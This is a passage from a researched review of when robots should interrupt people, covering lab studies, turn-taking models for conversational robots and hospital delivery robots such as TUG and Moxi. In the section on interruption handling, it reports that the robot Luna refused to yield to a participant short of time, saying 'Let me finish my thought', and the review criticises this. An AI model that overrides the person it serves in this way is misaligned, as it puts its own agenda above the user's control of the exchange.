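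The three conditions, with 14 people in each, differed only in what triggered the robot's approach. In the random condition, the robot waited for an arbitrary time, imitating robots that interrupt hospital ward staff regardless of what the staff are doing. In the model condition, the LDCRF determined when it approached. In the third, a hidden human operator watched the robot's camera feed and chose the moment.

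| Measure | Random | Model | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before approaching a busy person (mean) | 16.5 s | 49.4 s | 175 s |
| Wait before approaching an idle person (mean) | 19.3 s | 10.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Share of interruptions that came during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Interruptions per session (mean) | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Interruptions ignored per session (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
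| Delay before the person started helping, for interruptions begun during a build (median) | 45.8 s | 43.0 s | 17.0 s |
| Rating of the robot's timing and consideration, out of 10 (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the aware robot interrupted less often, chose better moments, worked more efficiently and earned higher ratings. The results support all four claims when a human chose the moment, but only the claims about better moments and higher ratings when the model chose. The model interrupted people as often as the random schedule did, and the differences in ignored requests and in delay were not significant. The delay result looked more promising in the earlier report, with a median of 21 seconds for the model and 48 for random timing (*p* = 0.08), but that analysis treated each interruption as a separate data point. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers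 averaged within each participant.

A smaller share of interruptions came during a build when the model chose the timing than when the timing was random, but the difference was only about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with almost 6 when human operators chose. The rule for approaching may partly explain why the model's improvement was so modest. The robot kept watching until it got five "interruptible" readings in a row, so a longer build gave the model more chances to be wrong five times in a row. Having the robot leave after a set time and come back later might have prevented some of these interruptions.

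Whether good timing made the robot more efficient also depends on whether its time at the observation point counts as wasted. The researchers left this time out because they assumed a robot could look for someone else to ask, but there was nobody else in this room. When a person was busy, the human operators kept the robot watching for about 160 seconds longer than the random schedule did, and saved roughly 29 seconds of delay afterwards. Good timing would therefore make a robot more efficient in a busy workshop, but probably not where only one person can help.

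The robot's ratings improved more than its timing did. Several people in the model condition cited its head movements and the way it stood silently in front of the table as signs of intelligence. The robot did both in every condition, but nobody in the other two groups considered them important. A few well-timed approaches may have led people to read more into the rest of its behaviour.

### Why people's own output did not change

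People completed about the same number of tasks in all three conditions (*p* = 0.8). The researchers mainly attribute this to participants managing their own workload by ignoring the robot when they had too much to do. Consistent with this, the human operators presented fewer requests than the random-timing condition did, but people ignored fewer of them, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

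People ignored about as many requests under the model as under random timing, so ignored requests don't explain why the model did no better. To explain that result, the researchers turn to earlier work on physical tasks. A pop-up window covers what someone is doing, but a robot leaves the half-finished structure in view, so people can finish a step before they respond to the robot. Bailey and Konstan had told their mid-task group to deal with each interruption at once, which may be why they found such large losses.

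Limitations of the study could also explain the result. The model moved only about one in eleven interruptions out of a build, and 14 people per condition is a small sample for detecting the effect of such a small change. Output was also a coarse measure, because everyone received the same four main builds with time limits. The email experiment by Mark and colleagues shows that people can keep up their output by working under more strain. Participants in the robot study filled in a workload questionnaire after each build, but the researchers did not list it among their outcome measures. The result is therefore good evidence that people can maintain their output when a robot interrupts at bad times, but weak evidence that bad timing does them no harm.

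People also disagreed about what good timing was. Both operators had the same instructions, yet one never interrupted a build and the other sometimes interrupted just before a build was finished. People started helping after about 10 seconds with the first operator and 23 seconds with the second. The researchers counted an interruption as well timed if the person had no build to do, but some participants welcomed one during a build because they wanted a rest or found the robot more fun than the work. If appropriateness depends on the judgment of the people affected, a model trained on observers' labels can only approximate it.

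### Showing urgency by the manner of approach

A robot that has decided to interrupt can show how much attention the matter deserves. In a 2011 University of Calgary study, researchers first asked three people to interrupt an office meeting without speaking, using only movements that a simple robot could copy. They peered in from a distance for minor matters, but came close and stayed until somebody responded for emergencies. In one emergency, a participant ran in and stood between the two people talking.

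The researchers then programmed similar behaviour into a wheeled robot with a cardboard box for a head and no face. Participants rated how interrupted each behaviour made them feel on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 19 when the robot approached slowly and stopped well outside the door, 44 when it came slowly right up to the person, and 64 when it came right up to them fast. Speed made a significant difference only when the robot came right up to people. Gaze and turning on the spot had no significant effect, although comments suggested that gaze helped people tell whom the robot was addressing. Many participants thought the fastest and most agitated approach meant there was a fire or some other emergency.

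The robot went through the behaviours in a fixed order, with most of the fast, close ones early on, so some of the difference may come from people getting used to the robot. Still, the result suggests a simple way to limit the harm of a wrong guess. A robot with a routine question can wait in the doorway, where a busy person can easily ignore it, and keep the fast approach for emergencies.

### What later work has changed

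The 2018 robot needed separate detectors for faces, limbs and objects, and it ignored urgency. In *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models*, Sasabuchi, Wake and colleagues (2025) used general-purpose models both to interpret the scene and to account for urgency. Their system chooses an action based on the person's situation and the robot's own, including how urgent its message is. They compared four designs on 84 situations. The first told a language model only where the person was looking, the second added a written description of the image, the third used the description alone, and the fourth passed the image directly to a model that could interpret it.

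When someone was phoning, taking photos or watching television, the three designs with access to the image always held back a routine update, while the design that received only gaze information always spoke. When the message was an urgent warning, the designs spoke in 11 of 12 cases. Waiting and speaking both seem defensible during the 25 harder activities, such as cooking or playing the guitar. The three designs with access to the image delivered a routine update in 5, 10 and 12 of these, so small differences in how the model received the scene considerably changed how often the robot spoke.

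Those models date from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes about what is in a picture. But better vision would not settle the 25 open cases, because the researchers had no agreed answers for them. A designer would still have to decide how much a routine update is worth to someone who is cooking.

Researchers have also become warier of tests on recordings. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) tested methods for proactive robots with a simulated person who adapts to what the robot does. The performance of leading earlier methods dropped sharply, and some added more work than they saved. The 2018 robot experiment, which Chernova also worked on, looks stronger given these results because it used real people who could learn to ignore the robot.

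In the assembly experiment, the robot took the initiative in every condition and only the timing varied, so the difference in ratings must come from timing. Some newer studies lack this control. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026), for example, reports negative reactions to a robot that started interactions itself, but its researchers could not tell whether families disliked the robot's initiative or its timing.

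Banerjee and colleagues designed their five-point scale partly for choosing whom to ask when several people are present, but they tested the robot with one person at a time. According to *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a review of proactive robots, these robots still mostly read individuals' signals. A robot that scores two people separately could rate both as interruptible and still interrupt their conversation. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs worked with a humanoid robot in an escape room. Their overall success rate was 93% when the robot spoke only if addressed, and 71% when it also contributed unasked. The researchers present this difference as descriptive, so it may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the unasked contributions helped.

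## Conversational robots: when to speak and when to stop

The workshop robot could watch somebody for a minute before it approached, but a robot in conversation often has less than a second to decide. Turn-taking, the way speakers coordinate who talks and when, happens very quickly. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises a comparison of ten spoken languages, in which answers to yes-or-no questions came on average 208 milliseconds after the question ended. The averages for each language ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. The average gap between question and answer was longer in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, at 750 milliseconds, according to *Expanded transition spaces*.

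To answer this fast, people start composing their reply while the other person is still talking, which means predicting how the turn will end. Waiting for silence would make them too slow. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* points out that finding a word and preparing to say it takes 600 milliseconds or more, and planning a sentence from scratch takes well over a second.

Many voice systems instead wait for a fixed length of silence. This works badly because people also pause in the middle of a turn. Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues examined six video calls in Turkish for *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) and found that the median pause within a turn was half a second. They calculated that a system would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every finished turn to speak during at most 10% of these pauses. As with the vacuum's cutoff, a longer wait reduces false alarms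 (speaking during a pause) but increases misses (staying silent after the person has finished). To reduce both, a robot needs better evidence about whether the speaker has finished.

### Predicting the end of a turn

In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, Skantze and Irfan (2025) combined two turn-taking models in Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask. TurnGPT uses the words, and voice activity projection (VAP) uses the sound.

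TurnGPT is a small language model that learned from 385,000 written conversations with a marker at the end of each turn. As new words arrive, it estimates the probability that the marker comes next. This probability should be low after "I would like to order a" and high after "Tomorrow" in reply to "When will you leave?" But people often pause after a complete clause and then carry on. Someone who has ordered a burger may be about to add fries, and the words alone don't show it. In Bayrak and colleagues' simulation, a Turkish version of TurnGPT shortened the 1.38-second wait by only about 0.1 seconds.

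VAP takes the last 30 seconds of audio from both speakers and predicts, about ten times a second, who will be talking during the next two seconds. *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Social Robot Mediation* (Cano, Pérez and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model divides the two seconds into four slots for each speaker, each containing speech or silence, and assigns a probability to each of the 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible patterns. Nobody has to label the training data, because the recordings already show who spoke next. The version in Furhat was trained on about 1,000 hours of American telephone calls.

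Skantze and Irfan reduce this output to two values. *p*<sub>now</sub> indicates who is more likely to speak in the next 0.6 seconds, and *p*<sub>future</sub> who is more likely to speak in the 1.4 seconds after that. The robot's response depends on both:

| Situation | *p*<sub>now</sub> favours | *p*<sub>future</sub> favours | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person has gone silent | Person | Person | Waits, for up to 3 seconds |
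| The person has gone silent | Robot | Robot | May speak once both have favoured it for 0.5 seconds |
| The person talks over the robot | Person | Person | Stops at the next word boundary |
| The person talks over the robot | Person | Robot | Carries on, since the person is probably just saying "yeah" |

Suppose someone says "So...", pauses, and then asks "do you have any favorite movies?" After "So", TurnGPT gives a 0.0 probability that the turn is finished and VAP still predicts that the person will keep speaking, so the robot waits. After "movies", both models indicate that the turn is over. If VAP misses the end of a turn, the robot uses a timer, which is shorter when TurnGPT gives a higher probability that the sentence is complete.

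Generating a reply and converting it to speech took about 1.5 seconds, so the robot starts drafting it while the person is still talking. It replaces the draft if later words change the meaning enough. For example, adding "you like" after "favorite movies" would not require a new draft.

VAP also monitors the robot's own voice. If a pause makes the robot sound finished, the robot looks away from the person to show that it will continue.

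The researchers adjusted the thresholds over four pilot experiments and describe the values as fairly arbitrary. But as with Horvitz's thresholds, any choice implies a view of how bad it is to interrupt someone compared with keeping them waiting.

### The comparison with a red light

Skantze and Irfan had 39 native English speakers, aged 20 to 73, talk for seven minutes with each of two versions of the robot. They discussed when lying is acceptable and when a robot should disobey, topics the researchers chose partly because people would need to stop and think. The baseline version waited for about a second of silence before it began to compose a reply. It could not listen while it spoke, and a red light showed people when it was not listening. Afterwards, participants played back the audio and marked where they felt the robot had not let them speak.

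| Measure | Predictive robot | Baseline robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of robot turns that interrupted the person | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Response time (median) | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |
| "The robot interrupted me frequently", out of 7 (median) | 3 | 6 |
| "The robot was slow to respond", out of 7 (median) | 2 | 3 |
| Participants who preferred it | 27 | 9 |

The remaining three had no preference. Fourteen people complained that the baseline gave them too little time or made them rush. But six of those who commented said that the red light helped them pace the conversation, and three found it more natural to be interrupted. Skantze and Irfan suggest trying a light on a predictive robot as well.

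The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. Only the predictive robot drafted replies in advance, which accounts for some of its speed, and only it let people interrupt. Participants were also told beforehand that they could talk to it as they would to a human, and were warned in a video that the baseline might cut them off. They could also mark an interruption when they stopped talking because the red light came on, which never happened with the predictive robot. Drafting cannot explain the lower interruption rate, however, because faster replies without a model of turn-taking would probably have led to more interruptions.

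People did not rate the baseline as significantly slower, even though its median response took 1.2 seconds longer. The researchers suggest that this was because the robot asked most of the questions, and a pause before a new question seems natural. Speed may matter more to someone asking for information. In *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) compared a version of VAP with cloud-based speech recognition in a shopping mall. The robot responded faster with VAP, visitors then responded faster too, and their ratings suggested that this improved the experience.

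Speech models that can listen and talk at the same time do not necessarily handle pauses well. When *FLEXI* (2025) tested several of them, all but one started talking in around 90% of the user's pauses.

### When the person interrupts the robot

In Skantze and Irfan's system, the robot stops if VAP predicts that the person will keep talking. Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, also considered why the person was interrupting. They first examined 246 interruptions in online videos of discussions, talk shows and White House press briefings. When the interrupter expressed agreement, the speaker carried on in all but one of 77 cases. When the interrupter disagreed, changed the subject or tried to take over, the speaker gave way about half the time.

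The researchers then built a robot called Luna, which used a language model to sort interruptions into four kinds:

| Kind of interruption | Example | Luna's response |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "That's a good idea" | Carries on, after a nod and a word such as "sure" if the person said more than a word or two |
| Assistance | Supplying a word or an idea | Nods, acknowledges it and carries on |
| Clarification | "What percent?" | Answers, then returns to what it was saying |
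| Disruption | Objecting or changing the subject | Usually stops at once |

If a disruption came in the first five seconds of Luna's turn, Luna asked to finish, summarised the rest and then stopped. Under two further rules that bypassed the language model, Luna stopped immediately when it heard its name or "stop", and finished its sentence if it had less than two seconds left to speak.

Twenty-one people aged 18 to 30 had five minutes to choose items for surviving in a desert, and they also prepared a talk on capital punishment. To provoke interruptions, the researchers had the robot, Luna, argue with people and occasionally talk for about a minute, sometimes about something irrelevant. They analysed 111 interruptions and judged that Luna had handled 104 (93.69%) successfully.

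Cao and colleagues report that the system identified 88.78% of intentions correctly. This figure includes 43 interruptions that the language model did not have to classify because Luna recognised its name or "stop". The model classified the other 55 with 80% accuracy. Some of its errors did no harm. For example, it mistook four disruptive questions for requests for clarification, but Luna answered them anyway.

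Luna may not have needed to distinguish between kinds of interruption. The researchers calculated that a robot that always gave way would have handled 84.68% of interruptions successfully, and one that ignored them all 27.03%, but they didn't test either robot. The first figure counts stopping for agreement or assistance as a failure, yet the researchers counted it as a success both times Luna stopped by mistake after someone had agreed with it. Luna's real advantage over a robot that always gave way may therefore be smaller than nine percentage points.

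Some participants would have preferred the simpler robot. Of the 18 who remembered interrupting, 14 found it easy to do so or were generally satisfied, but three wanted Luna always to stop immediately. One explained that they were using the robot as a tool, so their speech should take precedence. In one exchange, a participant short of time suggested using a pistol for signalling, and Luna replied, "Let me finish my thought", before recommending a break to reduce stress. It is hard to see why Luna should have been entitled to finish here, even if a human colleague may have some claim to do so.

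Luna also failed to detect some attempts to interrupt. The researchers noticed seven occasions when people silently signaled that they wanted to speak, for example by opening their mouths. A polite person may do this, and a robot that detects interruptions only from overlapping speech will keep talking.

### CommU joins a meeting

Furhat and Luna each talked with one person, so they never had to break into a conversation between others. In a 2018 experiment, CommU, a tabletop humanoid 30 centimetres tall, broke into conversations in groups of three people about food and travel in Japan and how to learn Japanese.

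To train CommU, the researchers filmed six pairs of students in conversation. At half-second intervals, raters scored how easily each student could be interrupted, from 1 (only for an emergency, such as a fire) to 7 (for any message). A small neural network learned to predict these scores from whether the student was speaking or had just spoken, and from the direction of their head and eyes. It did not use the words, because speech recognition at the time would have added too much delay.

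In the meetings, CommU scored each person separately but treated the moment as suitable only when all three scores were above 4, so one person who was talking could keep it quiet. The researchers compared three strategies: speaking immediately, waiting silently for a suitable moment, and raising a hand while waiting. A hidden operator chose CommU's remarks and sent each one while people were talking.

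The first two groups did not realise that the raised hand meant CommU had something to say. The researchers then had the robot add "Excuse me" after five seconds and, if necessary, "Can I say something?" later. The results come from the other four groups, 12 people in all. CommU waited significantly less time to speak when it raised its hand than when it waited silently. Raising its hand was enough 53% of the time, although some of these openings may have been lulls that would have come anyway. CommU needed "Excuse me" in another 35% of cases and the second request in 12%.

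Like the question in Horvitz's rule, a raised hand is an option between speaking and waiting. It is less disruptive than speaking, and people can ignore it without losing track of what they were saying. Participants tended to rate silent waiting as the most polite strategy and the raised hand as the best for a meeting. None of the differences in ratings were statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that signalling saves time than that people like it.

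More recent models can predict much more about a conversation between two people. Cano and colleagues added video to VAP for Haru, a robot meant to support such conversations, often by looking at the speaker or turning towards the quieter person instead of talking. On recordings made with Haru present, their best model scored an F1 of 0.92 for predicting that a speaker would continue and 0.85 for predicting a change of speaker. They have not yet shown that it runs fast enough on the physical robot. Even perfect predictions of who will speak next would not show whether the robot has anything worth adding.

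### Whose pauses the models misjudge

Misjudged pauses affect some speakers more than others. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, surveyed people who stutter about voice assistants. Of the 59 who had used one, 36 said that being cut off kept them from using it more. One participant said that having to rush made their speech worse, so an assistant that interrupts can cause more of the pauses it mistakes for the end of a turn.

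The researchers also tested an Apple system that detects the end of a spoken command. Its threshold was meant to cut off 3% of commands from the general population. In recordings from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off 23.8%, and for seven of them it cut off more than half. Higher thresholds reduced the problem but slowed the response:

| Threshold set for | Commands cut off | Delay after the person finished (median) |
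|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s |

No single delay before a robot speaks will suit everyone. In *See what I'm saying?* (Wu, Rough and colleagues, 2020), 16 native English speakers and 16 native Mandarin speakers used Google Assistant in English. The Mandarin speakers said it sometimes cut in while they were still looking for words, and one had to wake it again and repeat the command. The native English speakers complained that it was too slow.

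People with dementia may also need more time. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that they spoke more slowly, and recommends that systems wait longer before deciding that someone has finished. Two participants with dementia had so much trouble saying the correct wake word that the researchers had to exclude them from the accuracy analysis. People with this difficulty might also struggle to stop a robot like Luna by saying its name.

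Predictive models could help some of these speakers. If someone blocks on a word halfway through a sentence, TurnGPT can detect that the sentence is incomplete, which a silence timer cannot. But TurnGPT depends on an accurate transcript, and Lea and colleagues found word error rates averaging 49.2% for people with severe stutters before they adjusted the system. Skantze and Irfan's robot may also start talking after three seconds of silence, even if both models indicate that the person hasn't finished. Their participants were all native speakers without speech impairments, so the 6.9% interruption rate may not hold for other people.

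A robot could instead let people signal when they have finished speaking. In Lea and colleagues' survey, 27 people had devices with a button to hold down while speaking. All of them found it useful, and some said it made them feel less rushed.

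## Hospital delivery robots: one machine, different wards

Whether a hospital delivery robot arrives at a good time depends largely on how the ward works. People who talk to a robot have usually set aside a moment to do so, but a delivery robot arrives among people who are busy with something else, and it often cannot finish its job unless one of them stops to load or unload it.

### TUG on two wards

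The best-known evidence comes from a hospital that used the same robot in different kinds of ward. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnography, a study of people in their everyday setting, based partly on interviews. It compares medical units with post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth.

The robot, a box-like machine called TUG, carried drugs between wards. It navigated corridors and lifts on its own and announced "TUG has arrived" when it reached its destination. TUG could not detect whether it was a good time to interrupt, according to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the research.

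Staff on the post-natal ward loved the delivery robot, and one called it "my buddy". On the cancer ward, a member of the nursing staff who was on the phone told it to shut up and threatened to kick it in the camera. Some staff did kick it. Others felt disrespected, including one who always stood aside for patients and resented that the robot "just barrels right on".

Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients, whose needs shaped each unit's workflow, goals and use of space. According to Boinot's (2010) summary of the study in *A robot as a co-worker?*, constant emergencies often forced oncology staff to drop a task and take a patient to the operating room. The robot ran at fixed hours and somebody had to load its linen, so if everyone was away, the linen stayed where it was. On the post-natal ward, emergencies were rarer, and the maintenance worker who loaded the linen didn't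 have to move patients and was always there.

TUG did not detect whether people were busy on either ward. As an invented example, suppose it announces itself ten times a shift on each ward, and somebody is free to respond eight times on the post-natal ward and three times on the oncology ward. The same behaviour then causes two bad interruptions on the post-natal ward and seven on the oncology ward. Each bad interruption probably also does more harm on the oncology ward, so Horvitz's rule would set a higher threshold for speaking there.

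Besides interrupting staff on the medical units, the robot kept breaking down in crowded, cluttered corridors, and staff thought it took more effort than it saved. Later work sometimes leaves out these other problems and the wards that welcomed the robot. *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design* (2017), for example, cites the study only as a case of hospital staff rejecting delivery robots because of interruptions and distractions.

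### Who benefits and who has to make way

In 2016, a Danish hospital brought in mobile robots to pull heavy carts of cutlery through its basement, a job that had been hard on the kitchen staff. Four years later, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them from the kitchen, for *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*. They also watched two robots at work and took a tour led by kitchen staff.

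Much of the annoyance arose because these robots detected people and objects well enough to stop whenever something came close, which happened often in narrow corridors. They also drove slowly, often down the middle, so workers could not get past. If a box was left in the way, a robot might wait there until its battery ran out.

Eight of the 16 kitchen staff had gone back to doing some of the robots' work themselves because they couldn't rely on the robots. The robots only delayed the porters, who drove trucks through the same corridors. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. When a cart failed to arrive, the kitchen staff couldn't tell whether the robot had a fault or a porter had interfered with it.

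Responses to the robot varied from ward to ward in the hospital Mutlu and Forlizzi studied, and between two groups using the same corridor in the Danish basement. A robot that set off at the ideal time for the kitchen could still be in the porters' way, so no sensor could have found a time that was right for both groups.

Tornbjerg later did fieldwork at three Danish hospitals for a thesis, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023). The thesis concludes that successful deployments need a clear division of responsibility for the robots, suitable infrastructure and dedicated support staff. The basement deployment was weak in all three areas. The hospital had marked robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots left them to avoid obstacles, and nobody had formally decided whether robots belonged with the pedestrians or the trucks. The kitchen staff ended up looking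 after robots meant to help them. The hospital did not run a pilot test, which Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think might have revealed these problems.

### Interruptions in the emergency department

In *Robot, Uninterrupted*, Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) asked what a robot should do when somebody interrupts the doctor operating it. They started from the finding that emergency department staff face an interruption as often as once every six minutes, or up to 80 in an eight-hour shift. Some of these interruptions keep information moving between colleagues, so a hospital could not safely remove them all.

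In an online simulation, twelve emergency physicians pretended to steer a one-armed mobile robot through an ultrasound scan by clicking through footage of the robot with a patient simulator. An experimenter interrupted each physician once while they were questioning the patient, once while they were picking up the probe and once when they were about to scan, in random order. The physicians could ignore an interruption or spend about a minute dealing with it.

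| Interruption | What waiting would mean | Physicians who took it |
|---|---|---|
| A stable patient is ready to go home | The patient leaves later | 3 of 12 |
| A consultant calls about a broken leg | The consultant is unavailable for two hours | 12 of 12 |
| A patient's blood pressure has dropped, and they may have sepsis | A possibly life-threatening delay | 11 of 12 |

The consultant's patient was less sick than the one with possible sepsis, but everyone took the call. This fits the rule in Horvitz's Priorities system, since the call might take a minute, while missing it would delay a patient by two hours. A robot that ranked messages only by how sick the patient was would get this wrong.

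The physicians were also less willing to stop during a procedure or when they had to stay sterile, and less willing to leave the same patient a second time. A robot would need to keep track of earlier interruptions as well as the current scene.

Most of them wanted the robot to keep working while they were away. Of the nine who left while questioning the patient, eight had it continue with a standard set of questions. One suggested that a robot could also collect interruptions and summarise them at a suitable time, similar to how Priorities bundled emails. But others worried that a robot forwarding patients' questions would break up their work more.

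It is difficult for a robot to know when to check with staff, even for small requests. One physician pointed out that a patient who asks for water may be about to have a general anaesthetic, in which case a drink could delay the operation. A robot without this information has to ask somebody, which adds an interruption. The study gives good reasons for such worries, but it involved only twelve physicians and no real patients, so it can't show how often these problems would arise on a shift.

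### Moxi in Washington State

MultiCare, a health system in Washington State, introduced a delivery robot called Moxi in 2023. Moxi is about five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds, with lockable drawers, an arm for pressing buttons and eyes that can turn into hearts. In KUOW's *Robot joins the ranks at Spokane hospital*, a MultiCare executive said the health system tried Moxi because nurses were spending an average of 70 minutes of each 12-hour shift moving equipment, supplies and specimens. Announcing the robot at two Tacoma hospitals, MultiCare (2023) said it wanted nurses to spend their time on the care they had trained for.

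At the peak, MultiCare had 14 of the robots in five hospitals. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that Good Samaritan Hospital stopped using them in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025.

Nurses told Proof News that Moxi got lost, called for help at lift buttons and eventually needed a person to accompany it. At Good Samaritan, an intensive care nurse said she and her colleagues didn't give it blood samples because a late one might be unusable, and they would then have to take another from a critically ill patient. At Tacoma General, Moxi followed a nurse into a lift and wedged her in a corner, so she had to ride to its floor before going back to hers. Another nurse said they had used it to send candy to other floors more than for anything else.

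Some complaints had nothing to do with when or how the robot acted. It arrived at Good Samaritan during contract talks in which nurses were asking for extra staff so that they could take breaks. One nurse felt that management thought robots, but not nurses, were worth the money. The nurses' union, the Washington State Nurses Association, had said in *Tacoma General's newest employee works 22 hours a day* that it did not oppose Moxi in principle but objected to MultiCare bringing it in without involving nurses.

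MultiCare stopped because the cost did not match how much staff used the robots, according to its spokesman, quoted in *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Diligent Robotics, which makes Moxi, charges hospitals a recurring fee, and its new owner expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital. At $300,000 a year, ten deliveries a day would cost about $82 each, and a hundred a day about $8 each.

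The complaints help to explain the cost, since nurses who don't trust a robot use it less, which makes each delivery more expensive. But the robot might still have cost too much even if nurses had no complaints, because both hospitals already had pneumatic tubes for sending small items between floors. Diligent's chief executive replied that Moxi can handle bulkier loads and multi-stop deliveries, which tubes can't, and that MultiCare was an early partner that helped the company improve how Moxi uses lifts.

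Proof News spoke to only a small group of nurses, and the union had a dispute with the employer. A researcher found that all 19 Reddit posters who described direct experience with Moxi were negative about it, but unhappy users are probably more likely to post. The evidence of low use is stronger because Tacoma General's management also reported it.

### The evidence of benefit

Other hospitals still use Moxi. Diligent says it has deployed nearly 100 robots, which have completed more than 1.3 million tasks. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi. Five confirmed that they were still using it, and the others did not reply.

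*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) reviews the published evidence. In a 2011 study, an academic medical centre using TUG cut the time taken to prepare orders and the time between checking a medication and delivering it. In a four-week pilot of Moxi at three sites, deliveries grew significantly at one site. Another pilot found that Moxi delivered medication four times faster than before, but the baseline came from staff anecdotes.

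Counts of trips and steps are an even weaker measure of whether nurses benefit. Becker's Hospital Review's *MultiCare rolls out nursing aid robots to 2 hospitals* reports that Moxi saved nurses 4.92 million steps at a hospital in Spokane within months of arriving. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) argues that an automated trip may not free a continuous stretch of time for patient care. Ten free periods of three minutes, scattered over a shift, are harder to use than a free half hour, and a nurse who has to stop and load the robot may save no time.

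ChristianaCare, a health system in Delaware, published a much fuller account of its three robots in *Charting Nurse-led Innovation* (ChristianaCare, 2025). Between April 2022 and August 2025, the robots made more than 48,600 deliveries and travelled 8,300 miles, or about 0.17 miles per delivery, which a person could walk in three or four minutes. The average pickup and drop-off time was about 38 minutes, so most of that time probably went on lifts, doors, queues and waiting for people.

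Pharmacy technicians benefited most, because they could stay at their work instead of carrying medicines that would not go in the tubes. Nurses mainly received deliveries and rarely requested any. When they needed something from the next unit, they usually walked over and borrowed it, which took perhaps three minutes. Using the robot might take fifteen, because a colleague had to stop work, call it, wait, load it and send it.

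Nurses led this project from the start, with a $1.5 million grant, but their use of the robots stayed low. Their involvement did not make the robot suit urgent nursing work, though the union's demand for a say in such decisions may well be fair.

At ChristianaCare, deliveries also sometimes sat unclaimed because the robots chimed once on arrival and staff did not always hear it. An unnoticed chime had much the same effect as a miss, the opposite of the problem on the oncology ward, where TUG's speech was a false alarm whenever nobody could respond. A louder chime would have reduced the misses but disturbed more people.

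The hospital does not know how much time it saved overall, because it did not measure how long most tasks took before the robots came. It admits this in its report, and also admits that it promised nurses too much at the start.

### What fieldwork can and cannot show

*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems* argues that a laboratory cannot easily reproduce the complexity of a hospital. Its researchers spent 53 hours watching nurses in several units and identified 78 barriers to using robots and other technology, including a mismatch between the pace of the technology and the pace of the work. They concluded that robots currently suit background roles best. But they observed only day shifts, and ChristianaCare's robots were faster and needed less help at night and in the early morning, when the corridors were quieter.

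Fieldwork can also follow what people do once a robot has become part of their job. Participants in the laboratory experiment by Banerjee and colleagues could ignore the robot and leave after one session. The Danish staff had worked with their robots for four years, long enough for some to build workarounds and others to turn to sabotage. An experimenter would probably not have recruited the porters, since the robots were not meant for them. A short trial would probably not have revealed how much ChristianaCare's nurses relied on borrowing supplies, which the hospital itself noticed only when the nurses resisted using the robots.

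But fieldwork of this kind cannot isolate timing as the reason people dislike the robot. The oncology and post-natal wards differed in how often it interrupted at a bad moment, but also in their patients, clutter, workload and what staff gained from the robot, any of which could affect how people felt about it. Someone who has just moved a trolley out of TUG's way may also find its next announcement ruder because they are already annoyed. Banerjee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only the robot's timing.

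A hospital could combine the two approaches by keeping the robot's route and cargo the same on one ward and randomly varying, from week to week, whether it announces itself at once, waits for a quiet moment or sends a silent message. If complaints and delays changed with the robot's behavior, timing would be the likely reason, though the result might not hold on other wards.

### Better sensing or reorganised work

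A robot that could detect a phone call would have avoided the oncology ward's most quotable complaint. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison essay *Learning to love robots*, written years after the TUG study, Mutlu describes robotic assistants that recognise when people are busy and choose the right time to help. He also says designers need to study how people work and plan a robot's introduction.

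Sensing helps most when a suitable moment will come soon. Suppose a robot checks once a minute whether anyone is free, never makes a mistake, and each check is independent of the last. It waits two minutes on average on a ward where somebody is free at half the checks, and twenty minutes where somebody is free at one in twenty. On the second ward, even perfect sensing avoids an interruption only by making the delivery late, and the robot may block the corridor while it waits.

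Wards can reorganise the work so that deliveries don't depend on staff having a free moment. A ward might name one person to receive deliveries, or provide a locked cupboard where the robot can leave them. The post-natal ward already had a similar arrangement, because a worker was always there to load linen. ChristianaCare began setting up central supply rooms that its robots could reach reliably, so that nurses would rely less on borrowing from each other.

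This remedy also creates work, some of which can fall on the people the robot was meant to help. ChristianaCare's robots left insulin at or near the nurses' station instead of bringing it to the right nurse. This avoided an interruption, but nurses then had to look for the insulin or phone the pharmacy. The hospital also adjusted door timers, installed 60 request kiosks and at first employed one full-time assistant for each robot. Laurel Riek, who worked on the emergency department study, told Proof News that hospitals should start by giving nurses less work, fair pay and enough colleagues.

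Reorganisation seems the better remedy for most of these failures, because bad timing often came from nobody being free or two groups needing the same corridor. Sensing is more useful in the remaining cases, such as when a nurse will finish a call in a minute. Some improvements need neither. For example, a hospital that knows its oncology staff hate spoken announcements could turn them off on that ward.

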